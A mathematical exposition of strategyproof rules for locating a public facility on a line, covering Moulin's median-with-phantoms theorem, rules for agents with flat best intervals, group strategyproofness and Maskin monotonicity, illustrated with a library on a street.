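The theorem becomes easier to understand from the position of one agent. Fix the other $n-1$ reports and the $n+1$ phantoms. These are $2n$ numbers, and their two middle values, $\alpha \le \beta$, are the ends of their median interval. When the agent adds her report $x_i$, the median of all the numbers is $\alpha$ if she reports something below $\alpha$, $\beta$ if she reports something above $\beta$, and her own report if it lies between them. In symbols,

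$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \operatorname{med}\{x_i, \alpha, \beta\} = \min\{\beta, \max\{x_i, \alpha\}\}.$$

This is the point of the interval $[\alpha, \beta]$ nearest to her report. For the ordinary median on Ann's street, with one phantom at each end, Ann faces the numbers 0, 3, 9 and 10, so she can move the library anywhere from 3 to 9. Ben can move it anywhere from 2 to 9, and Cleo anywhere from 2 to 3. Each gets the available point nearest their peak, which is 3 in all three cases. If the planner uses two phantoms at 5 instead, she can add another phantom at each end without changing the result. Ann then faces 0, 3, 5, 5, 9 and 10, whose two middle values are both 5, so her report makes no difference. Cleo faces 0, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 10 and can choose anything from 3 to 5.

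An agent cannot affect $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because they depend only on the other reports and the phantoms. The rule picks the position in $[\alpha, \beta]$ nearest to her reported peak. If she reports her true peak, this is her favourite position in the interval because her preference is single-peaked, so she cannot gain by misreporting.

### From one agent to the whole rule

The one-agent formula is the core of the proof because every strategyproof rule that uses only peaks also has this form. With the other agents' reports fixed, an agent's menu is the set of positions she can produce by changing her report. The rule must always choose a best position for her from this menu, since otherwise she could gain by lying.

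The menu has no gaps. If it contained $a$ and $b$ but nothing between them, two agents could share a peak in the gap although one prefers $a$ and the other prefers $b$. The rule would have to give each of them her favourite, but it cannot, because it receives the same report from both. The menu also contains its ends. If it had points arbitrarily close to an end but not the end itself, an agent whose peak was at that end could always improve on her report. The menu is therefore an interval $[\alpha, \beta]$, and the rule must return the point in it nearest the agent's peak.

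What remains is to find out how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the other agents. With two agents on the street from 0 to 10, the first agent gets $\alpha$ by reporting 0 and $\beta$ by reporting 10, so $\alpha = f(0, x_2)$ and $\beta = f(10, x_2)$. But if we hold the first report at 0, what is left is a strategyproof rule for the second agent alone, and the same formula applies to it:

$$f(0, x_2) = \operatorname{med}\{x_2, f(0,0), f(0,10)\}, \qquad f(10, x_2) = \operatorname{med}\{x_2, f(10,0), f(10,10)\}.$$

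Four numbers, the outcomes when both agents report an end of the street, thus determine the whole rule. If the rule is anonymous, $f(0,10) = f(10,0)$, and only three numbers are left. These are the $n+1 = 3$ phantoms, and the two steps combine into

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \operatorname{med}\{x_1, x_2, f(0,0), f(0,10), f(10,10)\}.$$

Suppose the three outcomes are 0, 5 and 10. The phantoms at 0 and 10 cancel, so the rule is the median of the two peaks and 5. Ann and Cleo would get the library at 5, and Ann and Ben at 3.

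Weymark's proof adds agents one at a time. For any $n$, the phantom $b_k$ is the outcome when $k$ agents report the left end and the rest report the right end. Running an anonymous strategyproof rule on the $n+1$ such sets of reports therefore gives its phantoms.

### Rules that treat agents differently

If the rule need not be anonymous, it matters which agents report the left end. For each group $S$ of agents, let $a_S$ be the outcome when the members of $S$ report the left end and everyone else reports the right end. There are $2^n$ such numbers, and $a_S$ never rises when $S$ gains members. Moulin showed that the strategyproof rules that use only peaks are exactly the min-max rules

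$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \min_{S} \, \max\{a_S, \; x_i \text{ for } i \in S\},$$

where the minimum runs over all groups, including the empty one, whose entry is just $a_\emptyset$. Massó and Moreno de Barreda read these numbers as a distribution of power. If all members of $S$ report positions at or to the left of $a_S$, the library can't end up to the right of $a_S$, whatever the others report.

Suppose Ann is paying for most of the library, and she and either neighbour can together pull it left to 0. Ben and Cleo can pull it only to 5 without her, and no one can pull it left alone. Then $a_S$ is 0 for any group of two or more that includes Ann, 5 for Ben with Cleo, and 10 for every other group. With Ann at 2, Ben at 3 and Cleo at 9, the entry for Ann and Ben is $\max\{0, 2, 3\} = 3$ and every other entry is at least 9, so the library goes to 3. If Ann and Cleo swap places, so that Ann is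 at 9 and Cleo at 2, the smallest entry is $\max\{5, 3, 2\} = 5$, for Ben and Cleo, and the library goes to 5. The ordinary median is 3 in both cases.

Ching (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"*, writes these rules as medians whose phantoms depend on the order of the peaks. After the swap, the order from left to right is Cleo, Ben, Ann. Starting with the empty group and adding the agents in that order gives the values 10, 10, 5 and 0. The median of these four numbers and the peaks 2, 3 and 9 is again 5. If $a_S$ depends only on the size of $S$, the order makes no difference and the rule is Moulin's median with $n+1$ phantoms. If $a_S$ is 0 for every group that includes Ann and 10 for every other group, Ann is a dictator.

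### Voting between two fixed points

Moulin's theorem covers only rules that depend only on the agents' peaks, and people who quote it often omit this condition. A rule from Berga and Moreno shows why the condition matters. The planner names two points $a < b$ in advance, and each agent's reported preference counts as a vote for whichever she likes better. The library goes to $a$ if at least as many agents prefer $a$ as prefer $b$, and otherwise to $b$. No agent gains by voting for the point she likes less, so the rule is strategyproof, and it is anonymous because only the number of votes counts.

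No set of phantoms reproduces this rule. Let the two points be 1 and 6. Ann and Ben prefer 1 and Cleo prefers 6, so the library goes to 1. Now replace Ben with the agent who has houses at 2, 3 and 9. Her peak is also 3, but she prefers 6 to 1, so the library goes to 6. The peaks are 2, 3 and 9 in both cases, so a median with phantoms would choose the same location both times. An agent whose vote decides the result has a menu of two points, 1 and 6, which is the menu with a gap in the proof above.

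Several conditions exclude such rules. Moulin assumed that rules use only peaks. Ching assumed continuity, so that a small change in preferences cannot make the library's position jump. In 1995, Yves Sprumont assumed that the range, the set of positions the rule can return, has no gaps. Weymark proved that a strategyproof rule has a range without gaps exactly when it uses only peaks. The efficient version of the theorem needs no such condition, because an efficient rule returns $x$ whenever everyone's peak is at $x$, so its range is the whole street. Barberà and Jackson, in *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions*, dropped Moulin's assumption and described all strategyproof rules. Their description includes rules for breaking ties when an agent likes the two sides of a gap equally, but Weymark notes that they do not say how to construct these tie-breaking rules.

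The condition still matters when every agent's loss is simply her distance to the facility, even though her peak then determines her whole preference. The vote between 1 and 6 is still strategyproof and anonymous, and it now uses only peaks, but it is still not a median with phantoms. With three such agents, it chooses whichever of 1 and 6 is nearer the median peak, apart from ties. Massó and Moreno de Barreda found that all the additional strategyproof rules for symmetric preferences are of this type: min-max rules with jumps, where each jump happens exactly at the midpoint of a gap. An agent whose peak is at the midpoint is indifferent between the two sides. They recommend such rules when some positions are unavailable, for example when the street has only two vacant lots. The recommendation depends on symmetry. If the agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9 joins Ann and Cleo, the median peak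 is 3 and the library goes to 1. By reporting 9, she moves the median to 9 and the library to 6, and her loss falls from 11 to 10.

*Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2025) states Moulin's theorem for agents whose losses are distances. It assumes anonymity but requires neither continuity nor a range without gaps, so the two-point vote is a counterexample to the theorem as worded. The omission does not affect the paper's results about how close strategyproof rules can come to the smallest possible total distance. If all agents live at the same point, the smallest total is zero, and a rule that builds anywhere else exceeds it by an infinite factor. Any rule that guarantees a total within a finite factor of the smallest must therefore be able to return every point on the line.

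## Picking a point when agents have a flat best interval

To take a median, the planner needs one number from each agent. Ann, Ben and Cleo can report their peaks, but Dana, who has houses at 2 and 6, has a plateau of best points between them, and the planner must choose one to represent her. The choice makes no difference to Dana, but it does to her neighbours. If Dana replaces Ben, the other two numbers are Ann's 2 and Cleo's 9, so the library goes to whichever point the planner picks from Dana's plateau.

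Barberà (2007), in *Indifferences and Domain Restrictions*, warns that results proved for agents without ties don't always carry over to agents who are indifferent between some options. Some results only need a more complicated statement, while others fail. With plateaus, truthfulness is fairly easy to keep, efficiency requires the planner to pick the points carefully, and strong group strategyproofness is mostly lost.

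### A point that depends only on the agent's own plateau

The simplest approach is to choose in advance a rule for picking one point from any plateau, such as its left end, right end or midpoint. The planner applies the rule to each reported plateau and takes the median of the resulting points, with or without phantoms. With Ann at 2, Dana's plateau from 2 to 6 and Cleo at 9, these three rules put the library at 2, 6 and 4 respectively.

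Dana cannot gain by lying under any recipe. Fix the other reports and let $m$ be the outcome when she is honest. If $m$ is in her plateau, she already has a best point. If $m$ is to the left of her plateau, it is also to the left of her representative point, which lies in the plateau. Any other report leaves the median at $m$ or moves it further left, which is worse for her. The argument is the same if $m$ is to the right.

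The proof needs the representative point to lie in the agent's plateau. If the planner used the mean of each agent's locations instead, an agent could gain by misreporting them. An agent with houses at 2, 3 and 9 has her peak at 3 and her mean at about 4.67. Between Ann and Cleo, she gets the library at 4.67, where her loss is about 8.67. If she reports three houses at 3, the library moves to 3 and her loss falls to 7.

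### Points that depend on the other agents too

The planner could also let Dana's representative point depend on what her neighbours report. Berga (1998), in *Strategy-Proofness and Single-Plateaued Preferences*, showed that every strategyproof voting scheme for agents with plateaus works in two stages. A tie-breaking stage first selects one point from each voter's plateau, using a scheme that is itself strategyproof with respect to the other voters. A min-max rule, the kind Moulin found for single peaks, then turns the selected points into the outcome. As in Moulin's theorem, a voting scheme here uses only the agents' best points, so the result does not cover the vote between two fixed positions.

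Berga and Moreno give a rule of this kind. On a street from 0 to 10, the library goes to 5 if everyone's plateau contains 5, and otherwise to the rightmost left end of any plateau. If three agents all have the plateau from 3 to 7, the library goes to 5. If one agent's plateau is instead 3 to 4, it goes to 3. The rule now represents the two agents whose plateaus did not change by 3 instead of 5.

This rule is strategyproof. The library is never to the left of anyone's plateau, so only an agent whose plateau lies entirely to the left of the library could want to move it. Another agent's left end then determines the position, and she cannot change that left end. She could try to trigger the special case by reporting a plateau that contains 5. But that case requires all the other plateaus to contain 5, so their left ends, including the one that determines the position, are at most 5. Triggering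 it would therefore leave the library where it is or move it further from her.

A short argument shows why two stages are always enough. Take any strategyproof rule that uses only plateaus, and let $x$ be its outcome for some set of reports. Now replace each agent's plateau, one agent at a time, with the point of that plateau nearest to $x$. The outcome never changes, for the following reasons:

- With the other reports fixed, an agent's menu is an interval, by the same argument as for single peaks, and the rule must give her a best point from it.
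- If $x$ is in her plateau, her new peak is $x$. Since $x$ is on her menu, the rule must still return it.
- If $x$ is to the left of her plateau, her menu does not reach the plateau, so $x$ is the menu's right end. This is also the best available point for someone whose peak is at the plateau's left end. The case on the other side is the mirror image.

After the last replacement, everyone has a single peak, and for such reports the rule is a min-max rule. The outcome is therefore the point that a min-max rule selects when applied to one point from each plateau.

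No agent can move a neighbour's representative point to a position she herself prefers. If $x$ is outside Ann's plateau, she can only push it further away, and the neighbour's nearest point either stays where it is or also moves further from Ann's plateau. If $x$ is inside Ann's plateau, the neighbour's nearest point is either inside Ann's plateau too or as close to it as the neighbour's plateau allows.

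The tie-breaking scheme must also depend only on the agents' plateaus. Suppose Hal has houses at 0 and 10, and the planner represents him by whichever of the two Kim prefers. Kim lives at 4 and another neighbour lives at 3. Kim prefers 0 to 10, so the three points are 0, 3 and 4, and the library goes to the median, 3. If Kim keeps her peak at 4 but claims to prefer 10, the points are 3, 4 and 10, and the library goes to 4, where she lives. The choice between 0 and 10 is strategyproof by itself, since lying can only give Hal the point Kim likes less, but the combined rule is not.

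### How a tie can waste a chance to please someone

Suppose Hal and Iris each have houses at 0 and 10, so any position on the street is equally good for them. Jo has houses at 4 and 6. If the planner represents everyone by the right end of their plateau, the points are 10, 10 and 6, and the library goes to 10. Position 5 would be better for Jo and no worse for Hal or Iris.

Midpoints happen to work here, because all three are 5. But if Jo's houses are at 6 and 8, the midpoints are 5, 5 and 7, so the library goes at 5. Position 6 would be better for Jo and just as good for the other two.

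| How the planner picks | Jo's houses at 4 and 6 | Jo's houses at 6 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Left ends | 0 | 0 |
| Right ends | 10 | 10 |
| Midpoints | 5 | 5 |
| Points nearest to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pareto efficient positions | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 |

No recipe of this type makes the ordinary median efficient. The recipe picks some point $c$ from [0, 10], the plateau that Hal and Iris share. Since $c$ represents both of them, the library goes there. But Jo's plateau could overlap [0, 10] without containing $c$, and then moving the library into the overlap would help Jo without hurting Hal or Iris.

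These outcomes are still weakly efficient. If everyone strictly preferred some point to the right of the outcome, the outcome would be to the left of every plateau, and so of every representative point. But with $n-1$ phantoms, at least one representative point is at or to the left of the median. The same argument rules out a point to the left that everyone strictly prefers.

Yan and Chen consider rules that pick the point a fixed fraction of the way along each plateau and then take the median of these points and $n-1$ phantoms. They state a theorem that all of these rules are Pareto efficient, but Hal, Iris and Jo are a counterexample, since the family includes the ordinary median with right ends or midpoints. One rule in the family that is efficient is the leftmost rule applied to right ends, which builds at the smallest right end. Moving the library to the right would hurt the agent whose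 plateau ends there, and moving it to the left would help nobody, because no plateau lies entirely to its left. With Jo's houses at 4 and 6, this rule gives 6, and with houses at 6 and 8 it gives 8. But it takes no account of how many agents want the library further right, so with a hundred agents at 9 and one at 0, it would still build at 0.

### Pooling the ends of all the plateaus

To get an efficient outcome near the middle, the planner has to let the points that represent Hal and Iris depend on Jo's plateau. The planner can do this without picking representative points by listing both ends of every plateau, sorting the $2n$ numbers as $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_{2n}$, and building at $c_n$, the lower of the two middle numbers. If an agent has a single peak, the planner lists it twice.

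With Jo's houses at 4 and 6, the list is 0, 0, 4, 6, 10, 10, and the library goes to 4. With her houses at 6 and 8, the list is 0, 0, 6, 8, 10, 10, and the library goes to 6. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient.

The rule is strategyproof because an agent whose plateau does not contain $c_n$ has both endpoints on the same side of it and cannot move the outcome toward her plateau. Suppose her plateau is to the right of $c_n$. At least $n$ numbers in the list are at or to the left of $c_n$, and none of them are hers. They stay there whatever she reports, so the $n$-th number cannot move to the right. If her plateau is to the left of $c_n$, at least $n+1$ numbers are at or to the right of $c_n$, and none of them are hers, so the $n$-th number cannot move to the left. An agent whose plateau contains $c_n$ has nothing to gain.

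Nor can any other point beat $c_n$ in a majority vote in which indifferent agents abstain. Compare $c_n$ with a point $y$ to its right, and sort the agents into three groups:

- $a$ agents have plateaus entirely to the right of $c_n$. Only these agents can prefer $y$.
- $b$ agents have plateaus that end at or to the left of $c_n$. All of them prefer $c_n$ to $y$.
- $s$ agents have plateaus that begin at or to the left of $c_n$ and end to its right. None of them prefers $y$, since $c_n$ is in their plateaus.

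The agents in these groups have 0, 2 and 1 ends, respectively, at or to the left of $c_n$. Since there are at least $n$ such ends,

$$2b + s \ge n = a + b + s, \quad \text{so} \quad b \ge a.$$

At least as many agents prefer $c_n$ as prefer $y$. For a point to the left of $c_n$, the same count starts from $n+1$ endpoints instead of $n$, so strictly more agents prefer $c_n$ to that point.

This implies Pareto efficiency, because a point that was better for one agent and worse for none would beat $c_n$ by at least one vote to zero.

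The rule could use the upper middle number $c_{n+1}$ instead, and the proofs would be the same with left and right exchanged. It cannot use the point halfway between the two middle numbers, because for two agents with single peaks that gives the halfway rule again.

When every agent has exactly two houses, as Hal, Iris and Jo do, the pooled list is the list of all the houses, so its lower median minimizes the total distance to them. With Jo's houses at 4 and 6, the total is 22 at position 4, compared with 30 at position 10, where the right-end rule puts the library. The planner therefore gets both truthful reports and the smallest total distance. This does not carry over to agents with more houses, because their plateaus depend only on their two middle houses, and the pooled list leaves out the rest.

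### Majority winners and fixed ballots

Finding majority winners from the ends of plateaus predates the literature on strategyproof rules for agents with plateaus. Fishburn (1973) proved that, when there are finitely many options, the options that no other option beats by majority are exactly those from $c_n$ to $c_{n+1}$. On the line, this is the median interval of the pooled ends. If every plateau is a single point, the result reduces to Black's. Each peak then appears twice in the list, so with an odd number of agents both middle numbers are the median peak.

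Barberà and Moreno (2008), in *Top Monotonicity*, credit Fishburn with this extension of Black's result. They also use a looser notion of a median, the weak median. A point that is best for at least one agent is a weak median if the agents whose plateaus lie entirely to its right don't outnumber all the other agents, and likewise on the left. When agents have plateaus, a weak median may not be a majority winner. For example, when Jo's houses are at 4 and 6, position 10 is a weak median because only Jo's plateau is entirely to its left and none is entirely to its right. But 10 loses to 5 by one vote to zero, with Hal and Iris abstaining.

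The rules in Moulin's 1984 paper, *Generalized Condorcet-winners for single peaked and single-plateau preferences*, add $n-1$ fixed ballots, called phantoms, to those of the $n$ agents and choose a Condorcet winner, an option that no other option beats by majority. Moulin characterised these rules for single-peaked and then single-plateau preferences, in both cases using two conditions known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow's version requires the choice from a set of positions to depend only on how the agents rank the positions in that set. John Nash's version, as stated in Bossert and Peters's *Single-Plateaued Choice* (2012), requires that if some positions become unavailable but any of the chosen ones remain, exactly those remaining ones are chosen from the smaller set.

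The midpoint rule violates Nash's condition. With Jo's houses at 4 and 6, it builds at 5. Suppose the land left of 4 is then sold. The best available stretches are now [4, 10] for Hal and Iris and [4, 6] for Jo. Their midpoints are 7, 7 and 5, so the rule builds at 7, although 5 is still available. The pooled list becomes 4, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, and its lower median is still 4. In general, restricting the street to an interval moves every end outside it to the nearest available position. This doesn't change the order of the list, so if $c_n$ is still available, it is still the $n$-th number.

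The pooled rule therefore combines two older ideas. Fishburn located the majority winners by pooling the ends, and Moulin based a family of rules for agents with plateaus on majority winners. Yan and Chen keep their own tie-breaking simple and refer to Moulin for a careful treatment of ties. The connection to Moulin's rules is easy to see when the number of agents is odd. If half of the $n-1$ fixed ballots are at each end of the street, they cancel out, and the unbeaten points are those from $c_n$ to $c_{n+1}$.

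With other fixed ballots, the choice among unbeaten points can affect Pareto efficiency. Suppose only Hal and Jo live on the street, with Jo's houses at 4 and 6, and the planner adds one phantom at 0. The phantom appears twice, so the list is 0, 0, 0, 4, 6, 10, and the unbeaten points run from 0 to 4. Always choosing the left end is strategyproof, and so is always choosing the right end, by the same counting argument as before. But 0 is unbeaten only because the phantom votes for it, and it is not Pareto efficient, because 4 is better for Jo and no worse for Hal.

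Moulin also showed that no wider class of preferences is compatible with both conditions. A flat stretch at the top of agents' preferences does not cause majority cycles, but indifference elsewhere can, as an example from Fishburn shows. Adapted to the street, the example has five agents and three vacant lots, at 1, 5 and 9. Two agents like 9 best, then 5, then 1. One likes 5 best, then 1, then 9. The other two live at 1 and take a bus to anything more than three blocks away, so 5 and 9 are equally bad for them. Lot 1 beats 9 by three votes to two, 9 beats 5 by two votes to one, and 5 beats 1 by three votes to two. Every lot loses to another, so there is no majority winner.

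In her December 2025 note, Berga builds rules one agent at a time, and Nash's condition is also one of the three requirements she uses. The others are strategyproofness and plateau-onliness, which means that a rule uses nothing about an agent except her plateau. When the other reports are fixed, the new agent faces a menu $[\alpha, \beta]$. If her plateau does not intersect the menu, she must get the endpoint nearest to it. If the two overlap in more than one point, strategyproofness for her allows any point in the overlap, and the choice matters only to the other agents. Any construction of this type has to specify that choice, which does not arise with single peaks.

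### Lying in groups

The median of representative points remains group strategyproof. Suppose a coalition could move the library to the right from $m$ and make all its members better off. Then $m$ was to the left of every member's plateau, so their representative points were all to the right of $m$. Changing points already to the right of $m$ cannot move the median to the right, so no such coalition exists. The pooled rule is also group strategyproof, because both ends of each member's plateau are to the right of $m$. Yan and Chen prove group strategyproofness for their family of rules, including when agents can hide locations or report them more than once.

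The rules above do worse on strong group strategyproofness, because whenever their outcome is Pareto inefficient, agents can lie in a way that helps somebody and hurts nobody. Under the right-end rule, for example, Hal and Iris can each report two houses at 5. The library then moves from 10 to 5, which helps Jo and leaves Hal and Iris no worse off.

The problem remains even without the inefficiency. In an example from Yan and Chen, one agent has a plateau and the other two have peaks at its ends. Suppose Dana has houses at 2 and 6, Ann lives at 2 and Leo lives at 6. If the rule puts the library at 2, Dana can report both houses at 6, which moves the median to Leo's address. If the rule puts it anywhere else in her plateau, she can report both houses at 2, which moves it to Ann's. In both cases Dana is no worse off and a neighbour gains.

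The example works for any rule that returns the ordinary median when all three agents have single peaks, including rules that don't pick a fixed fraction of each plateau. If such a rule puts the library anywhere but 6 when Dana reports her true plateau, she can lie to help Leo, and if it puts the library at 6, she can lie to help Ann. (If the library were outside her plateau, she would gain from either lie herself.) The pooled rule, which gives 2 here, is therefore open to this kind of favour too, and no other way of breaking ties would prevent it. Unlike the favour to Jo, this one makes another neighbour worse off.

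Yan and Chen also show that placing two phantoms at the same point in the middle of the street does not help. Suppose both phantoms are at 5, Dana's neighbours both live at 6, and the planner uses left ends. The five numbers are 2, 5, 5, 6 and 6, so the library goes to 5. If Dana reports both houses at 6, the library goes to 6, which both neighbours prefer.

They conclude that most of their rules fail the strong version, and their example leaves out the case in which all phantoms are at the same end of the street. One such rule builds at the smallest right end, and it is strongly group strategyproof. The library moves right only if every agent whose plateau ends there misreports, and they all lose by it. Moving it left helps nobody. If Dana's two neighbours are both at 9, the library goes to 6, the closest point to them that Dana is still happy with. So the planner can get the strong version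 by accepting an extreme rule.

Yan and Chen's rules are strongly group strategyproof if every agent has a single best point, but this may be less protection than it seems when a preference is almost flat. Erin, who gives her shop at 12 a weight of 1.01 and the others a weight of 1, has a single peak at 10. If her neighbours live at 4 and 10, the median is 10. By reporting 4, she can move the library to 4, which saves the neighbour there 6 steps and raises her own loss by 0.06.

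## How the outcome responds when preferences change

Strategyproofness compares the outcome of an honest report with the outcome of a lie. People's honest reports also change when they move house or change their minds, and a planner may want the library's location to respond in an orderly way. Researchers call several requirements of this sort "monotonicity". Some limit the direction in which the library may move, some list changes that should leave it where it is, and some require that when one person's preferences change, the other residents all gain or all lose.

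### Following a report or ignoring it

If one agent's report moves to the right, the median never moves to the left. Klaus and Protopapas (2020), in *Solidarity for public goods under single-peaked preferences*, call this property peak-monotonicity. It is not enough to ensure truthful reports, because the mean has it too, and agents can gain by misreporting when the mean is used. Unlike the mean, the median does not change when Cleo's report changes from 9 to 12.

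Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, the working paper behind their 1983 article, call a rule uncompromising if changes like Cleo's never move the library. If an agent's peak is on one side of the library and her new peak is on the same side or exactly at the library, the library must stay where it is.

For a rule that uses only peaks, this property implies strategyproofness. Suppose the library is at $m$ and an agent's peak is to the right of it. Any report at or to the right of $m$ leaves the library at $m$. Suppose some report $p$ to the left of $m$ moved it right, to $m'$. Since $p$ is to the left of $m'$, any other report up to $m'$ would also give $m'$. This is a contradiction, because $m$ is one of those reports and it gives $m$. So a lie can only leave the library where it is or move it left, away from her peak.

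A strategyproof rule is not always uncompromising. For example, the vote between positions 1 and 6 is strategyproof when agents care only about distance. With Ann at 2, Ben at 3 and Cleo at 9, the library goes to 1. If Ben moves to 5, he is still to the right of 1, but the library moves to 6. Border and Jordan proved that a strategyproof rule is uncompromising if it respects unanimity, which means that it builds at $x$ whenever everyone's peak is $x$. The vote doesn't respect unanimity because it can only build at 1 or 6.

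They also found that a differentiable uncompromising rule (one without kinks) must be constant or dictatorial. By the one-agent formula, when an agent's report changes, the library either moves with it by the same amount or stays where it is. Switching between the two creates a kink, so a differentiable rule must either always follow the same agent's report or never respond to any report.

With plateaus, the median of representative points still does not change when an agent's plateau shifts but stays on the same side of the library. The same is true of the pooled rule, which takes the lower median of all the plateaus' ends. But an agent's plateau can now also contain the library, and strategyproofness barely restricts how the library responds to her. Suppose the planner builds at the right end of Dana's plateau unless the plateau contains 9, and in that case at the left end. Dana always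 gets a best point, so she cannot gain by lying. If her plateau shifts right from [2, 8] to [3, 9], however, the library moves left from 8 to 3. With single peaks, no strategyproof rule that uses only peaks can move the library in the opposite direction to an agent's peak.

### Staying put when the outcome has not fallen

Eric Maskin proposed a different requirement in 1977. Suppose the library is at $x$ and an agent's preference changes. If every position she liked no better than $x$ is still no better than $x$ for her, a Maskin monotonic rule must leave the library at $x$.

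Maskin studied planners who design a game whose equilibria produce the right outcome, instead of asking agents for honest reports. If $x$ is an equilibrium outcome of the game, no agent can reach anything she likes better by changing her own move. This remains true when preferences change, as long as no outcome rises above $x$ in anyone's ranking, so $x$ is still an equilibrium outcome. A rule that the game implements must therefore still choose $x$.

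When preferences are single-peaked, the median rule keeps the same outcome if that outcome does not fall relative to any other position in anyone's ranking. If the library is at 3 and Cleo's peak is to the right of it, she prefers 3 to every position on its left. If her preferences change but 3 does not fall in her ranking relative to any other position, she still likes none of those positions more than 3, so her new peak is at 3 or to its right. The median rule is uncompromising, which means it does not respond to such a change, so the library stays at 3.

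Strategyproofness alone does not guarantee Maskin monotonicity. Berga and Moreno identified what is missing as a form of non-bossiness. Satterthwaite and Hugo Sonnenschein introduced that idea in 1981 for private goods, where an agent is bossy if she can change what others receive without changing what she receives. With one library, everyone receives the same thing, so their version holds automatically. Berga and Moreno use two versions that compare losses instead:

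- A rule is non-bossy if no agent can, by changing her report, move the library between two positions that are equally good for her.
- A rule is weakly non-bossy if no agent can do this when the two positions are equally good under both the preference she had and the one she reports instead.

The vote between 1 and 6 shows the difference between the two versions of non-bossiness. Suppose Ann prefers 1, Cleo prefers 6, and a third agent lives at 3.5, which is 2.5 steps from each. The tie sends the library to 1. If the third agent reports a peak at 6, the library goes to 6 but her loss stays at 2.5, so the vote is bossy. This doesn't violate the weak version, because the preference she reported ranks 6 above 1. Berga and Moreno proved that, among strategyproof rules for single-peaked agents, the non-bossy ones are exactly Moulin's min-max rules, whose ranges have no gaps.

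Their second theorem says that, with single peaks, a rule is Maskin monotonic if and only if it is strategyproof and weakly non-bossy. To see why Maskin monotonicity implies strategyproofness, suppose an agent with preference $u$ could report $v$ and move the library from $x$ to a position $y$ that she likes better. Let $w$ be a single-peaked preference with its peak at $y$, under which she prefers a position to $x$ only if she already did under $u$. If she switches from $u$ to $w$, Maskin monotonicity keeps the library at $x$, because no new position has become better than $x$. If she switches from $v$ to $w$, it keeps the library at $y$, because $y$ is now her peak. The other agents' reports are the same in both cases, so the rule would have to choose both $x$ and $y$ for the same set of reports, which is a contradiction.

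For the other direction, suppose an agent's preferences change and the library moves from $x$ to $y$, although $x$ has not fallen in her ranking. Since the rule is strategyproof, she liked $x$ at least as much as $y$ before the change, and she still does because $x$ has not fallen. Strategyproofness also implies that she now likes $y$ at least as much as $x$. So she is now indifferent between them, her peak lies between the two, and she prefers positions between $x$ and $y$ that are close enough to $y$ over $x$. If she had strictly preferred $x$ to $y$ before, she would also have preferred $x$ to the positions closest to $y$, and $x$ would have fallen. So she was indifferent before too, and weak non-bossiness rules out the move.

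Berga and Moreno also give a strategyproof rule whose outcome can change even though the chosen position has not fallen in any agent's ranking. Agents vote between positions 1 and 6, and if all of them are indifferent between the two, the rule chooses the one on the side of 3.5 with more peaks. Suppose three agents with asymmetric preferences have peaks at 3, 3 and 4 and are all indifferent between 1 and 6. The library goes to 1. If one peak moves from 3 to 4 and its owner is still indifferent between 1 and 6, the library goes to 6. The rule is still strategyproof because the switch makes no agent better or worse off.

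### Why plateaus leave only constant rules

The argument about positions just short of $y$ fails if an agent's new plateau contains both $x$ and $y$, because the agent then prefers no position to either of them. When preferences can have plateaus, only constant rules are Maskin monotonic.

Suppose a Maskin monotonic rule can return two positions, $x$ and $y$. We start with reports for which it returns $x$ and change the agents one at a time, giving each the same preference with the plateau $[x, y]$. Each change makes $x$ one of that agent's best points, so $x$ has not fallen in the agent's ranking and the library stays at $x$. If we start instead with reports for which the rule returns $y$, the same changes leave the library at $y$. Both sequences end with identical reports, so the rule would have to return both $x$ and $y$ for them, which is impossible.

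Berga and Moreno point out that this is essentially Tatsuyoshi Saijo's 1987 argument. It rules out even a dictatorship. If Dana decides alone, the library must stay at 2 when her peak widens from 2 into the plateau [2, 6], but it must stay at 6 when her peak widens from 6 into the same plateau. The argument depends on the rule choosing a single position, since a planner who could choose a set of positions might include both.

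Non-bossiness is equally demanding. Hal's plateau is the whole street, so every position is equally good for him, and he would be bossy if his report could move the library at all. Any other agent might also have such a plateau, so under a non-bossy rule nobody's report can move the library, and the rule is constant.

Strategyproofness ensures that agents can't gain by lying, but an agent with a plateau may do just as well by lying as by telling the truth. Suppose the planner uses the median of left ends, Dana's true plateau is [2, 6], and her neighbours are Ann at 2 and Cleo at 9. Any report whose left end is between 2 and 6 serves Dana as well as the truth does, whatever the others report. The library could therefore end up anywhere from 2 to 6, depending on which one she sends. Berga and Moreno combine their results with a theorem of Saijo, Tomas Sjöström and Takehiko Yamato, who studied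 when asking people directly yields the intended outcome whichever report they send among those that are best for them whatever the others report. The min-max rules meet this condition when agents have single-peaked preferences, but only constant rules meet it when agents have plateaus.

### A weaker condition that some rules meet

Berga and Moreno's fix, weak Maskin monotonicity, requires the library to stay at $x$ only if positions that tied with $x$ are still no better than $x$ and positions that were strictly worse are still strictly worse. The proof above no longer works, because an agent whose preferences change from a peak at $x$ to the plateau $[x, y]$ used to find $y$ worse than $x$ and now finds it just as good. The weak and ordinary versions are equivalent when preferences are single-peaked.

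With plateaus, a rule is weakly Maskin monotonic if and only if it is strategyproof and weakly non-bossy. The "if" direction has a short proof. Suppose an agent's preference change meets the stricter conditions and moves the library from $x$ to $y$. Since the rule is strategyproof, she did not prefer $y$ before. If she had strictly preferred $x$, she would still prefer it and could get it back by reporting her old preference, which contradicts strategyproofness. So she was indifferent before. The stricter conditions then imply that she now likes $x$ at least as much as $y$, and strategyproofness implies that she likes $y$ at least as much as $x$. She is therefore indifferent under both preferences, so a weakly non-bossy rule cannot have moved the library.

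Some ways of picking a point from a plateau meet the condition and others don't. Suppose Hal's two neighbours live at 0 and 10. Under the median of midpoints, his plateau [0, 10] puts the library at 5. If he sells his house at 10 and buys one at 8, his plateau becomes [0, 8] and the library moves to 4. Both positions are among his best before and after the change, so he has moved his neighbours' library without affecting himself. Any method that picks the point a fixed fraction of the way along the plateau, strictly between the ends, has the same fault, because a small shift of one end moves the chosen point but keeps it inside both the old and new plateaus.

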